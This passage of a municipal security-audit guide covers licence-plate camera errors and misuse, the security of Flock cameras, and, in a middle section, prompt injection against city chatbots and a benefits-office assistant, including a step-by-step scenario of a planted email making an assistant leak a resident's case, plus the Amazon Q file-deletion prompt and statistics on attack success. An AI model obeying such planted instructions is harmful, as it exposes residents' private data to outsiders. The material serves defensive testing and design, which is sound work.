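Errors may also affect the same people repeatedly. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes Colorado drivers whom police stopped because of confusion between a zero and the letter O. One said that officers received an alert every time a camera detected his car. A hundred false alerts a day could therefore affect a hundred drivers once each, or repeatedly disrupt a much smaller group's drives to work.

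A camera can read a plate correctly and still flag a car that isn't stolen. In two months of 2025, Los Angeles officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate matches, but the cars turned out not to be stolen. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General says that late updates can leave a recovered car's plate on the list. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 alerts as stops. The inspector general did not go that far, and warned that the records of what officers did were incomplete.

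### The Colorado theft charge

In September 2025 a police sergeant came to Chrisanna Elser's door in Denver and gave her a summons for stealing a package worth $25 or less. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that Flock cameras had recorded her truck in the small town of Bow Mar between 11:52 and 12:09 on the day of the theft. The sergeant told her there was "no doubt". He also had a doorbell video of the thief, whom he believed to be Elser, but he refused to show it to her. He declined to look at the recordings from her truck.

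The cameras had correctly identified Elser's truck, but she had driven to a tailor more than a quarter of a mile from the theft. She spent days collecting her truck's video and location records, her phone's location history and images from the tailor's building. The police chief voided the summons on 15 October, more than two weeks after the sergeant's visit. The town later said it would discipline the sergeant, according to The Colorado Sun.

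The sergeant's mistake resembles the one behind the false alerts. Suppose cameras correctly recorded 50 vehicles in the town around the time of a theft. At most one belongs to the thief, so without other evidence, the chance that any given vehicle is the thief's is at most 2 percent. It could be lower, because the thief may have come on foot. The doorbell video, which Elser later saw online, showed the thief running away and not getting into a truck.

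The last stage of the test plan might have prevented this charge if the tester had asked what officers would infer from a correct plate read and what other evidence they would need before accusing someone. Tests with altered plates would not have prevented it, and neither would a more accurate camera.

### How much the defences help

A developer can train a model on altered examples labelled with the right answers, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. This works best against alterations like those in the training set, and an attacker can look for others. The training can also make the model slightly worse on ordinary pictures. Kalidasu and Ganapathy also suggest measures such as compressing and re-sharpening each image. They expect some of these to stop simple attacks like theirs, but did not test them. A city that rents its model should ask the vendor for the attack success rate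 before and after adding any of these defences, measured on alterations the developer did not use in training.

A second sensor can check the first. If a plate belongs to a blue van but the camera sees a red car, something is wrong. Suppose such a check in the example city removed 90 of the 100 false alerts and 5 of the 95 correct ones. Officers would then receive 100 alerts, 10 of them wrong. This assumes that whatever fools the plate reader doesn't also fool the second check, which may not hold. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that their illusion fooled the face matcher and two kinds of fake-detection software at once, all of which worked from the same image.

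Different hardware doesn't guarantee independence either. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) tested an attack on face recognition that uses near-infrared light, which people can't see. In digital tests, the attack avoided recognition in 65 percent of attempts on average and impersonated someone else in 52 percent. Extra descriptions of a car can also give police false confidence. After an attempted carjacking in San Diego, officers without a plate number searched for a red Alfa Romeo and arrested the occupants of a different one that had been five miles away. One of them spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Institute for Justice.

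Human confirmation before action has the best record in Roseville. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether police still want the car. An officer then has to see the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher before making a stop. The department reported the figures itself, but the steps address both misreads and outdated lists. They are also practical for the example city, where checking 195 alerts a day at two minutes each would take six and a half hours of staff time. At the worst rate in the table, the same work would take more than 36 hours a day, and staff would probably start approving alerts without checking them properly.

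The person who confirms an alert has to be able to reject it. Los Angeles policy required officers only to attempt to verify an alert before a stop, and even a careful check of the plate can miss an error if another agency hasn't updated its list. In the Colorado case, a human reviewed the evidence but had already decided what it meant. Someone who isn't pursuing the suspect should therefore review any accusation based on camera records, along with any evidence the accused person offers.

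Confirmation does nothing about evasion, because a plate that the camera fails to read produces no alert for anyone to confirm.

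## Testing chatbots and AI assistants against planted instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in the text that a language model reads, and the model may carry it out. This can do more than an altered number plate, which can make a camera misread a car.

The example city's website chatbot is open to this kind of attack, and a second system may soon be too. The benefits office wants an AI assistant for staff that reads residents' emails, looks up their cases and drafts replies. For a higher fee, the vendor offers a version that also sends the replies and moves appointments.

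### How a planted instruction works

The chatbot receives the contractor's standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about city services, in the same stream of text as all its other input. Developers train models to give these instructions priority, but this behaviour is only learned and sometimes fails.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the chatbot that is meant to override its standing instructions. If it works, the chatbot may reveal those instructions or write something offensive under the city's logo, and a screenshot could embarrass the city. But only the attacker receives the answer, and a chatbot that can read only public documents cannot disclose confidential records.

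In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in a document, email or web page that the model reads, and the victim is usually someone else. With the more expensive staff assistant, an attack could go like this:

1. An outsider emails the benefits office what looks like an ordinary question about a claim. The email also contains text meant for the assistant, perhaps formatted so that a caseworker won't see it.
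2. A caseworker asks the assistant to deal with the morning's emails.
3. The program puts the email into the same text as the caseworker's request.
4. The model takes the planted text for part of its task and looks up another resident's case.
5. The assistant includes details of that case in its reply and sends it to the outsider.

The outsider never logged in, and the caseworker did nothing unusual. The city had authorised the assistant to read cases and send emails, so the access controls did not block either action.

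The chatbot is also open to indirect injection, for instance through instructions planted in a resident's letter attached to council papers in its retrieval store. A false fact in the store is a different problem, because it misleads the chatbot but contains no instruction.

Researchers have found such weaknesses in widely used office products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which a planted email entered the document store of an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote emails containing sensitive information and a copy of the planted text, so the attack could spread between mailboxes.

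### Why the harm depends on three things together

The attack on the benefits office works only if the assistant can access private data, read untrusted text, and send or change something. If the assistant can't open case files, it has nothing to leak. If it reads only text that city staff have written, an outsider can't plant an instruction in it. If it can't send anything, the stolen details stay in a draft on the caseworker's screen.

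| System | Private data | Untrusted text | Power to send or change | Likely worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions | No | Yes | No | Residents get false advice |
| Chatbot that also changes bookings | Yes | Yes | Yes | A stranger sees or cancels someone's appointment |
| Assistant that drafts replies | Yes | Yes | No | A careless caseworker sends a bad draft |
| Assistant that also sends replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | A case file goes to an outsider |
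| Assistant that searches the city's own rulebook | No | No | No | An ordinary wrong answer |

The rule is most reliable for data theft, since other harms need fewer conditions. An assistant that can delete files can do damage without reading anything private, and a planted sentence can make a summary misleading even if the assistant can't act. Help Net Security reported that a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding assistant Q contained a prompt telling it to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a fix two days later.

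An assistant's ability to send data out is also easy to overlook. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant read hidden instructions on a documentation page and sent code and an access key to an outside web address, which belonged to a service the product allowed by default. An auditor should count any ability to contact an outside website as an ability to send data, even if the assistant has no email account.

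### How exposed governments are

NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, surveyed 51 state and territorial technology chiefs in 2025. Help Net Security reports that 82 percent of them, or about 42, said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 percent the year before. The survey didn't cover cities, and the reported use includes employees who only use AI to tidy up their own writing, which exposes them to little untrusted text.

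The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (March 2026) calls prompt injection attacks "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments. It bases this judgement on how widely governments have adopted generative AI, how susceptible the models are, and what attackers intend. It also says attackers are already testing prompt injection as a way to steal information and get into systems. These are good reasons to expect attacks, but they don't show how many have happened, and most of the examples that Help Net Security repeats from the report are demonstrations.

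A city's risk therefore depends more on what its AI assistants can read and do than on how many of its employees use AI. Heaton considers local governments especially exposed if their tools handle outside emails, documents or forms, and more so if the tools can take actions or modify data. A benefits office can't avoid this exposure, because it has to accept mail from the public.

### How well defences hold up

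Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can find out how the defence works, see what it blocks and try something else. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks broke all 12, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the defence's design, a standard assumption in security because designs leak and many products are on public sale.

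Given this result, a city shouldn't accept a near-zero attack success rate from a vendor without asking whether the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks. The result doesn't mean that nine in ten ordinary attempts succeed, because the attackers were specialists with time to adjust their methods. A dishonest claimant without that skill or time would succeed much less often.

AI developers have since trained newer models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, shows a large improvement in the company's own tests. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks.

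The same report includes a harder test, which used 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan that were selected from public contests. It measured how often at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded. The rate was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for its predecessor. Astra's rate is higher than the 0.21 percent implied by OpenAI's own test partly because each scenario was attempted 15 times. But if each attempt had a 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3 percent of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger too.

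| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks | 2.87% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | Not given | 8.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | Not given | 27.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
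| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% in 200 |

The figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross. If OpenAI used the same test for both GPT-6 models, indirect attacks succeed almost 14 times as often on Sol as on Astra, so it isn't enough for a contractor to say that the chatbot runs on "GPT-6". OpenAI released a newer pair of models on 17 November with their own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and a city whose contractor has switched to one of them should use the figures in that report.

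A model's task can matter as much as which model it is. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, come from the technology news site VentureBeat. The model never failed while writing code in a restricted setting, but it failed often when it controlled a computer through the screen. The benefits office can therefore learn very little about an email assistant from a coding tool's low failure rate.

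Results also depend on who designs the scenarios. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) report in *ENT-IPI Bench* that eight leading models, working as office assistants, each failed most of 147 adversarial workplace scenarios. Their employer, Alice, is an AI safety company, so it has an interest in alarming results, just as a model's developer has an interest in reassuring ones. The test also took place in August, before GPT-6 Astra was released. Still, its scenarios are closer to the work of a benefits office than a coding test is.

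### What a 1 percent success rate means

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent reduces the attacker's chance to about 10 percent, but it rises to 63 percent again if the attacker sends 1,000 messages.

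Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent. They were probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average attack success rate of 1 percent could mean that every task fails once in 100 attempts, or that one task in 100 fails every time. In the second case, more attempts against the other 99 tasks gain the attacker nothing, and the city can fix the problem by finding the weak task.

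An AI system is rarely safe from a determined group, even if the average attack is unlikely to succeed. The Decoder reported that in a public contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents built from 22 models. Only about 3.4 percent of the attacks succeeded, but every agent failed at least once.

An attacker can make rapid attempts on the public chatbot because he sees each answer within seconds and can adjust his next message. The city can slow him down by limiting messages per user, although he can get round the limit by using several connections. An attacker who emails the staff assistant may never learn what it did with the email, but he can practise on his own subscription to the same product.

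### A chatbot defence designed for governments

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots. The layers check permissions, look for known attack patterns, compare a message's meaning with typical attacks, keep a running risk score for the conversation, look for unusual behaviour, require several models to agree, and pass difficult cases to a person. They are combined so that an attack that gets past one layer will face another.

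Patil simulated four of the seven layers, leaving out permissions, agreement between models, and human review. The simulation ran 1,436 scenarios, of which 716 were attacks and 720 were harmless. The four layers detected 72.9 percent of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 13.8 percent of the harmless messages and conversations.

To avoid turning residents away, the design blocks a message only if there is further evidence against it, and otherwise lets it through with a flag for later review. This reduces wrongly blocked cases to 2.9 percent. Patil's comparison with other products pairs that figure with the 72.9 percent detection rate, which includes attacks that the system only flagged. It should be paired with the share of attacks that the system blocked, which was 29.3 percent.

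All 21 blocked cases behind the 2.9 percent average came from the 150 harmless conversations with several messages, so the system blocked 14 percent of these and none of the other harmless cases. Residents asking about a benefit will often need to send several messages. At the simulation's rate, about one in seven of those who do would lose access partway through, although Patil's design would then offer them a member of staff.

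Patil wrote those 150 conversations and also used them to define normal behaviour for the layer that detects unusual conversations, so the false-alarm test reused conversations already used to set up the system. Real residents, who write in several languages and change the subject, could set off more alarms.

The attack results have a similar problem. The system detected all of Patil's own gradual, multi-message attacks, but only 71.2 percent of one outside collection of harmful requests and 47.0 percent of another. An earlier version, tested on scenarios Patil had written, had a reported rate of 91.5 percent. Patil acknowledges that such scenarios make the system look better. The outside collections supplied 516 of the 716 attacks and consist of plain requests for harmful material. None of the 716 attacks was an instruction planted in a document or email.

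The simulation also gives little support to the idea that layers back each other up. For 43.6 percent of the attacks, the layer that compares meanings was the only one that caught the attack. No other layer was the only one to catch more than 1.1 percent. An attacker who learned to avoid the layer that compares meanings would face a much weaker system, but Patil did not test attackers who adapt.

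A simulation by a design's own author can show that the parts run together and expose weak spots. CivicShield's simulation did this well. It caught all ten requests about hacking in the weaker outside collection but only two of ten about harassment, because its attack examples were mostly about hacking. The simulation can't show that the design would protect a real city. Someone else would have to test that by attacking a working version with all seven layers that handles real residents' questions.

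The false alarms matter even if detection improves. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations a month are attacks. At the simulated rates, the system would detect about seven of them and raise about 1,380 false alarms. If staff took five minutes to review each alarm, they would spend about 115 hours a month on false alarms.

### A test protocol

The city should use its contractual right to run tests on a separate copy of the whole assistant, with the real settings but data about invented residents. Staff should guard the text of successful attacks as carefully as the altered plates from the camera tests.

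Testers take their goals from the threat model. For the staff assistant, one threat might be an abusive former partner who wants someone's new address. The tester then invents a resident, gives her an address that appears nowhere else, and counts an attack as successful if that address appears in a message to an outsider. Testers will argue about the results if the goal is vague, such as "make the assistant misbehave".

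The tester should then run both fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed set, repeated unchanged on every new version, shows whether the assistant has got better or worse at resisting those attacks. The set becomes less useful as models improve, and OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. Adaptive attacks need a specialist who knows which defences are in place and can revise each failed attempt. Skill makes a large difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest in November 2026 in which only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model at all. The contest covered more than prompt injection, but it suggests that a city can conclude very little from an afternoon of failed attempts by two employees.

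Some test attacks should span several messages. For an email assistant, this means a thread in which the first messages are harmless. The technology company Cisco found that the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74 percent with one message to 24.68 percent over several. Other models did better over several messages than with one, so neither test can replace the other. Cisco also found that one model's attack success rate fell by about 45 percentage points with its reasoning mode on. The tester should record such settings and repeat the test if the vendor changes them.

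Testers also need to run each attack several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Running 30 attacks ten times each gives 300 results, but these are weaker evidence than results from 300 different attacks. The test report should give both the number of different attacks and the total number of runs.

Finally, the tester should group the results by harm. A test of the staff assistant might produce these invented results:

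| Harm | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a resident's details to an outsider | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Moves or cancels an appointment | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Gives the caseworker a false summary | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Reveals its standing instructions | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All attempts | 1,200 | 83 | 6.9% |

The overall rate mostly reflects the least serious problem. If the vendor stopped the assistant from revealing its instructions, the total would fall from 6.9 to 1.9 percent, but residents' details would be no safer. The 0.7 percent rate for disclosing those details, in the top row, matters most. If attempts were independent, an outsider who sent 100 emails would have about a 49 percent chance of getting someone's details. The zero for appointments doesn't prove that they're safe, because 300 failed attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

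The report should also record whether a caseworker would have noticed the attack. A caseworker who sees a strange reply may report it the same day, but a hidden leak can continue for months. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

### Filters and design limits

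Heaton recommends both filters, which try to recognise planted instructions and stop them, and design limits, which restrict what an assistant can do after it has followed such an instruction. A filter gives no protection against an attack it misses, but an assistant that can't open a file won't leak it, however well written the planted text is.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs in usefulness |
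|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Known attacks and careless new ones | Blocks some honest residents, especially those with unusual wording |
| Least privilege | Leaks of any record outside the current task | The assistant can't compare cases or find patterns across them |
| Separation of untrusted text | Planted text reaching the part that acts | Unusual requests go to a person |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that a person can recognise | Staff time and slower replies |

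Filters are quick to add and need no change to the assistant. Patil expects them to cause particular trouble for people who aren't writing in their first language, people with cognitive disabilities, and users of non-Latin scripts, whose text a filter may garble while cleaning it. These residents may also find it hardest to complain. A filter is therefore a reasonable extra safeguard, but a poor reason to give an assistant more power.

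Under least privilege, the assistant can open only the case the caseworker is working on, and only until that work is done. The program around the model has to enforce this, because a standing instruction not to open other cases is only text, and a planted instruction may override it. The limit stops the former partner from obtaining an address in someone else's file. It also prevents some useful work, such as finding every family affected by a new rent rule. The office could do this with an ordinary database search, or with a second assistant that reads case files but no emails.

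The city can separate untrusted text by splitting the assistant in two. The first part reads the email, has no access to records, and fills in a short form with a case number and a type of request chosen from a list. The second part never sees the email and acts only on the form. A planted instruction can still make the first part choose the wrong type of request, so the program should check that the case number belongs to the sender. The form must not have a free-text box, because the instruction could reach the second part through it. This makes the assistant less helpful to residents whose situations fit none of the categories, and their emails still have to go to a caseworker.

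Requiring human approval before an action seems the simplest limit, but its effectiveness depends on who decides when to ask. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, with and without a policy telling the model when to get the user's approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, but its rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it). These tests were not mainly about planted instructions, but they do show the weakness of relying on the model to decide when to ask. The city should instead have the software hold back every outgoing message until a caseworker presses a button.

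The caseworker also needs to see the actual recipient, text and attachments, not the assistant's description of them. Approving 200 replies a day at one minute each would take more than three hours, and staff may start to approve them unread, as they might with too many plate alerts. The office can reduce the load by requiring approval for everything except fixed acknowledgements that contain no case details.

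For the example city, the cheaper version of the assistant is the better purchase. The caseworker already has to read and approve each draft before sending it, and the city can add the limit on case files without losing much. The version that sends replies itself would save perhaps a minute per email, but it would remove the review that keeps a successful injection from getting past the caseworker's screen.

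## Checking accounts, permissions, logs and devices

A city can test its cameras and chatbots thoroughly and still lose control of residents' data through an old password. The best-documented security failures of city AI systems happened because an outsider found a device without working protection or an authorised person ran searches for private reasons, not because someone fooled a model.

Nearly all of these cases come from the United States and involve licence-plate readers, mostly Flock's. Reporters have found much less about benefit systems and chatbots, perhaps because their logs rarely become public. Misuse that leaves a record, such as a police search, is also more likely to be found than a problem that leaves none, such as a missed plate. So the cases can't prove that misused accounts are more common than attacks on models, but they do justify checking accounts early, especially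 as much of the work needs only a staff list and a spreadsheet.

### The flaws in Flock's cameras

On 5 November 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines published a white paper on Flock's plate readers, audio detectors and Android apps. It contained 51 findings, according to the website SimeonOnSecurity. The site sorts the weaknesses reported in Flock's products into classes such as weak logins, missing encryption, exposed networks, poor physical protection and outdated software, none of which is specific to AI.

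Flock Safety (2025) replied the next day that Gaines had compiled findings he had already published, and that the company had entered the earlier ones in a public register of vulnerabilities. It argued that an attacker would need physical access to a device and detailed knowledge of its hardware. It told customers to take no action, saying that none of the flaws affected their ability to do their public safety work.

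A plate reader hangs on a pole beside a road, so the need for physical access protects it less than it would protect a machine in a locked room. The assurance about police work also concerns availability, but drivers have more reason to care about confidentiality.

In December 2025 the technologist Benn Jordan, working with Gaines, found Flock cameras streaming to the open internet without a username or password. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* put the number at 60 or more. These were Condor cameras, which follow people instead of reading plates. The missing authentication let anyone who found the feeds online watch them, download 30 days of video, change settings and read log files. A reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone.

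Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) attributes the issue to a troubleshooting interface that was temporarily reachable on a very small number of devices. Flock said it had fixed the problem and told the affected customers. It denied that outsiders could control the cameras or reach customer accounts, and said the video was comparable to what anyone could see from a public road.

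The two accounts of what outsiders could change may both be accurate, if outsiders could alter a device's settings but not move its lens. The comparison with a public road is less convincing, because a passer-by can't replay 30 days of video from a playground, and Jordan showed that he could identify individuals from the footage.

In September 2026 a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a Flock plate reader mounted above a road and copied almost all its data. 404 Media and *WIRED* analysed the files. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the camera held an encryption key in unprotected storage, and that this key unlocked much of the recorded video and many still images. Much of the most sensitive data stayed encrypted. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that the hackers said they were also publishing their method so that others could copy it.

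The size of the leak is uncertain. Sinkewicz and TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) both give a figure of 1.6 million images. According to passages of the original report quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026), that figure comes from the camera's logs and covers all the images it had generated over about 21 days. These showed roughly 50,200 vehicles, or about 32 images per vehicle. The camera may have stored far fewer images when the hackers took it. Even so, more than 27,000 clips are hard to reconcile with Flock's 2025 statement, reported by Constantin, that images stay on a device only briefly after upload.

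Six days after the story appeared, Castaldo announced that Flock had added Secure Boot to its older cameras. This feature checks at each stage of start-up that the software comes from the manufacturer and nobody has modified it. Castaldo said it fixed the flaw that had let thieves reach stored images, and that nobody had reached Flock's cloud through a stolen camera. But Secure Boot does not itself encrypt data or move a badly stored key. A city should ask for the results of a test on an updated camera, since Bishop Fox's main test ended in March, months before the hackers published their files.

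Only researchers, journalists and one group of hackers are known to have got into these devices. The reports don't identify any resident whom a stalker found through an exposed or stolen camera. Harm by authorised users is much better documented.

### Misuse by people with a login

A police officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched Flock's records for his estranged wife's car 717 times between 1 September 2024 and 30 June 2026. WSB-TV's *Affidavit* (2026) reports that he searched both on and off duty, using a department-issued laptop and phone. His stated reasons included road rage, theft and drug possession, but investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation. The log had held evidence of the searches for almost two years when he told his supervisor about them on 10 August, after The Washington Post contacted his wife. He said he had wanted to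 know where his children were. Police arrested him the next day.

OECD's *Florida Police Officer Arrested for Misusing AI-Enabled Flock Cameras* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, lists the case as an AI incident. The AI read the plates, and nothing suggests that it misread them. The failure was in the supervision of a valid account. But the AI made that failure more harmful, because without automatic plate reading the officer would have had no searchable record of his wife's movements.

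The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, counts at least 50 officers whom authorities have charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the targets were current or former partners, those people's new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases. Flock replied that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Forty-six is about 1 in 3,000 of those users, but it includes only officers who were caught, so the true share must be at least that high. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within weeks.

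The longest public list of plate-reader abuse is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). It had more than 150 incidents in late August, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), and 279 by the autumn. The institute compiles it from media reports and public records. It covers only fixed, always-on plate readers, not vehicle-mounted readers or speed, toll and red-light cameras.

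The total includes errors and accusations as well as proven abuse. In a version with 197 entries, about 30 were errors, such as a misread plate that led to a wrongful stop. Many entries record accusations, some with no detail beyond "unspecified misuse". The institute also often lists each officer separately, so eight suspensions in DeKalb County, Georgia, count as eight entries. But it believes that many incidents are missing, because officers rarely give specific reasons for their searches. The list may be growing rapidly because more departments are reading their logs, rather than because misuse is increasing.

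Public logs have exposed several officers. According to Sarasota Magazine (2026), a USA Today reporter counted roughly 335 searches for a single target by one officer in Sarasota, Florida, and the police department learned of them from the reporter's email. But releasing unredacted logs can warn a suspect or reveal police interest in someone who did nothing wrong. 404 Media found at least four police departments that had released full search logs without redacting anything, even the plate numbers officers had searched for.

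A city can replace each plate with a random code, using the same code whenever that plate appears so that outsiders can still count repeated searches. The code shouldn't be calculated from the plate number alone, because a computer could run every possible number through the same calculation and recover the originals. The city also has to remove names from the typed reasons for searches.

The codes would stop residents from checking the search logs for their own cars, and such checks have helped victims. On a website that collects search logs, a woman in Georgia learned that her former boyfriend, a police chief, had looked up her plate and her daughter's roughly 600 times. The city could let registered owners ask about searches for their cars and withhold only those connected with an open investigation. Someone outside the police department should handle the requests.

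### Checking the accounts

The auditor starts with a list of every account that can open the system. The list should come directly from the software, because a department may remember only its own staff. In the example city, the plate-reader system might have 231 accounts, of which 200 belong to serving officers. Suppose 12 of the other 31 belong to people who have left, six to people who have changed jobs, eight to the vendor's support staff and three to computer programs. Nobody can explain the last two, so the city should suspend them while it finds out who used them.

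Vendor accounts and outside agencies need particular attention. According to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Flock assured police customers that it gave the Department of Homeland Security no access. The company later confirmed that it had given access to four federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, in a pilot. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that "Flock City PD", a supposed police department owned by Flock, had searched real cameras for real people. A reviewer who saw that name in a log might mistake it for another town's police department.

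Sharing settings can also give many people access at once. The police oversight board of the City of Berkeley (2026) reports that the statewide search feature left enabled in Mountain View allowed more than 250 California agencies to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The auditor should therefore list the agencies that can search the city's records, as well as the individual users.

Machine accounts let programs exchange data, for example to update the list of stolen cars each night. They often use a long-lived access key instead of a password, like the exposed key that Flock's lawyers described. Each account needs a named owner, an expiry date and only the rights required for its task. An AI assistant that can open case files also needs an entry in the list of accounts.

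The auditor should next check whether everyone must use a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Flock made this mandatory for all users only in August 2026, according to its chief executive's post *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). The auditor should try to sign in from an unfamiliar computer, then try again through the phone app and the password-reset page, because one of these may skip the second factor.

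A second login factor, such as a one-time code, mainly stops outsiders who have stolen a password, but it also makes it harder to borrow a colleague's account. According to the Institute for Justice, an Indianapolis officer allegedly used another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. A colleague can still choose to share the code, however, and the Haines City officer could have entered his own.

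To remove the accounts of people who have left, a city needs to compare its account list with its personnel records, preferably every week. Oakland County, Michigan, is investigating a former deputy for allegedly using Flock after leaving the sheriff's office. The comparison should also cover staff who are suspended or on leave. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search the network while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. An officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times although she had a protection order against him. A departure, suspension, period of leave or protection order should trigger an immediate review of access.

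If a leaver's account is still open, the auditor should look at its last login before closing it. A login after the person's final working day is a possible breach and needs an investigation.

The auditor then compares what each person can do with what the job requires. Henrico County, Virginia, found that its fire marshals could use Flock even though state law prohibited them from doing so, and removed their access. A sensible division of permissions for the example city's plate readers might look like this.

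| Role | Access the job requires | Access to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol officer | Current alerts | Past movements of any car |
| Detective | Searches connected with a case | Control over which agencies can search |
| Administrator | Opening and closing accounts | Plate searches and deletion of log entries |
| Vendor engineer | Camera status and faults | Plate searches without a support request |
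| Log reviewer | The complete log | Plate searches |

Some patrol officers will need to search past movements in an emergency. The city can grant them access for a few hours and record who approved it. This takes more effort than giving everyone full access, but it leaves fewer accounts that a thief or jealous partner could use.

Keeping records for a shorter time also limits the damage. In August 2026 Flock cut its recommended retention period for new customers from 30 days to seven, while existing customers kept the period they had. A seven-day limit would prevent someone from reconstructing last month's movements, but it would do little to stop an officer who checks a car's current location several times a day.

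### Checking the devices

An external scan shows which cameras, servers and control pages respond to requests from anyone on the internet. The city's security staff can scan the city's own network addresses, but this won't find Flock's roadside cameras, which connect through mobile networks. For those, the vendor has to supply the addresses and permit the scan, or hire a tester and hand over the full results. The scan should cover maintenance pages as well as the officers' login page, because the Condor exposure involved a troubleshooting interface. A clean scan is little evidence that the system will still be secure a month later, since a technician may open a maintenance page for a repair and forget to close it.

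The city should also compare the inventory with the equipment on its streets. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, could not determine who owned several Flock cameras there or whether anyone had access to their data. In Millcreek, Utah, officials removed a Flock camera from city property because they couldn't find out who had installed it. A software export would not have revealed either problem, but road maintenance crews could report unfamiliar cameras as they work.

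For each device and each of the benefits office's servers, the auditor then records the operating system, the date its maker stops supporting it and the date of the last security patch. If support ends before the contract does, the city needs a replacement date or a written explanation of who will write the patches. A vendor's promise to write its own patches, like Flock's for its first-generation cameras, doesn't count as a support date.

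The last device check is to find out what a thief would get. The city can set up a spare camera in a municipal car park, let it photograph only staff vehicles for a few weeks, and give it to authorised specialists as if they had stolen it. They should report:

- how many images they recovered and how old the oldest was
- whether any key on the device opened other cameras or the vendor's cloud
- how long the vendor took to notice that the camera was missing and cancel its access

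The longer a camera keeps images, the more records a theft can expose. The camera stolen in September logged about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day, according to Slashdot. At that rate, a camera that keeps images for 21 days would expose about 69,000 vehicle records, with some cars appearing many times. The testers should also look for records that the camera should have deleted. In Bangor, Maine, cameras made by Leonardo kept data longer than the 21 days state law allowed, and the company's technicians could not fix the problem.

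### Reviewing the search log

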